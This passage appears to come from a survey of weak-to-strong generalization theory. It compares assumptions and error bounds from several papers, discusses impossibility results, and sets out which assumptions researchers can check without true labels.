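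| Lang and colleagues | Enough of the teacher's errors have correctly labelled neighbours | Neighbours have the same true answer | A consistent student that fits the labels well has a limited error, which can be below the teacher's |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Random fixed features, unlimited data and a well-chosen stopping time | The teacher learns it accurately, and errs only because it has too few units | The student's error can be far below the teacher's without pre-training |
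| Dong and colleagues | Linear regression on fixed features with a normal distribution | Both models can represent it almost perfectly | The student averages out the teacher's variance in features they do not share |
| Yao and colleagues | Normally distributed inputs that vary most in one direction | It depends on one direction, close to that of greatest variation | Pre-training lets the student approach the truth, up to a limit set partly by the teacher |

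The results of Medvedev and colleagues do not conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, because only Yao and colleagues assume a target too hard to learn from a random start.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification. The bounds show two main limits on the student's performance, the teacher's own error and a training objective that rewards agreement with the teacher. The lower bounds are needed to establish limits because an upper bound below the teacher's error guarantees only that the student improves on the teacher, and one above it leaves open whether the student improves at all.

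Impossibility results can apply more broadly than guarantees, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Li and Cai's two-case example uses only a linear student and squared error, but it shows that no method can detect a gain from unlabelled data in every situation. Their exact formulas are more limited, covering penalised regression and gradient descent stopped at a fixed time, but not a student whose settings change with the labels or a network that learns new features during fine-tuning.

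The label-free measure of Xue and colleagues is compatible with this impossibility result, because it can rank teachers for a given student without showing that the student has outperformed any of them.

Researchers can check some of these assumptions on a real model without true labels, by measuring misfit, how much two models' features overlap, and how often a student changes its answer between paraphrases. They need true labels to check whether neighbouring inputs share an answer, whether the inputs the teacher mislabels have correctly labelled neighbours, and whether the student can represent the target.
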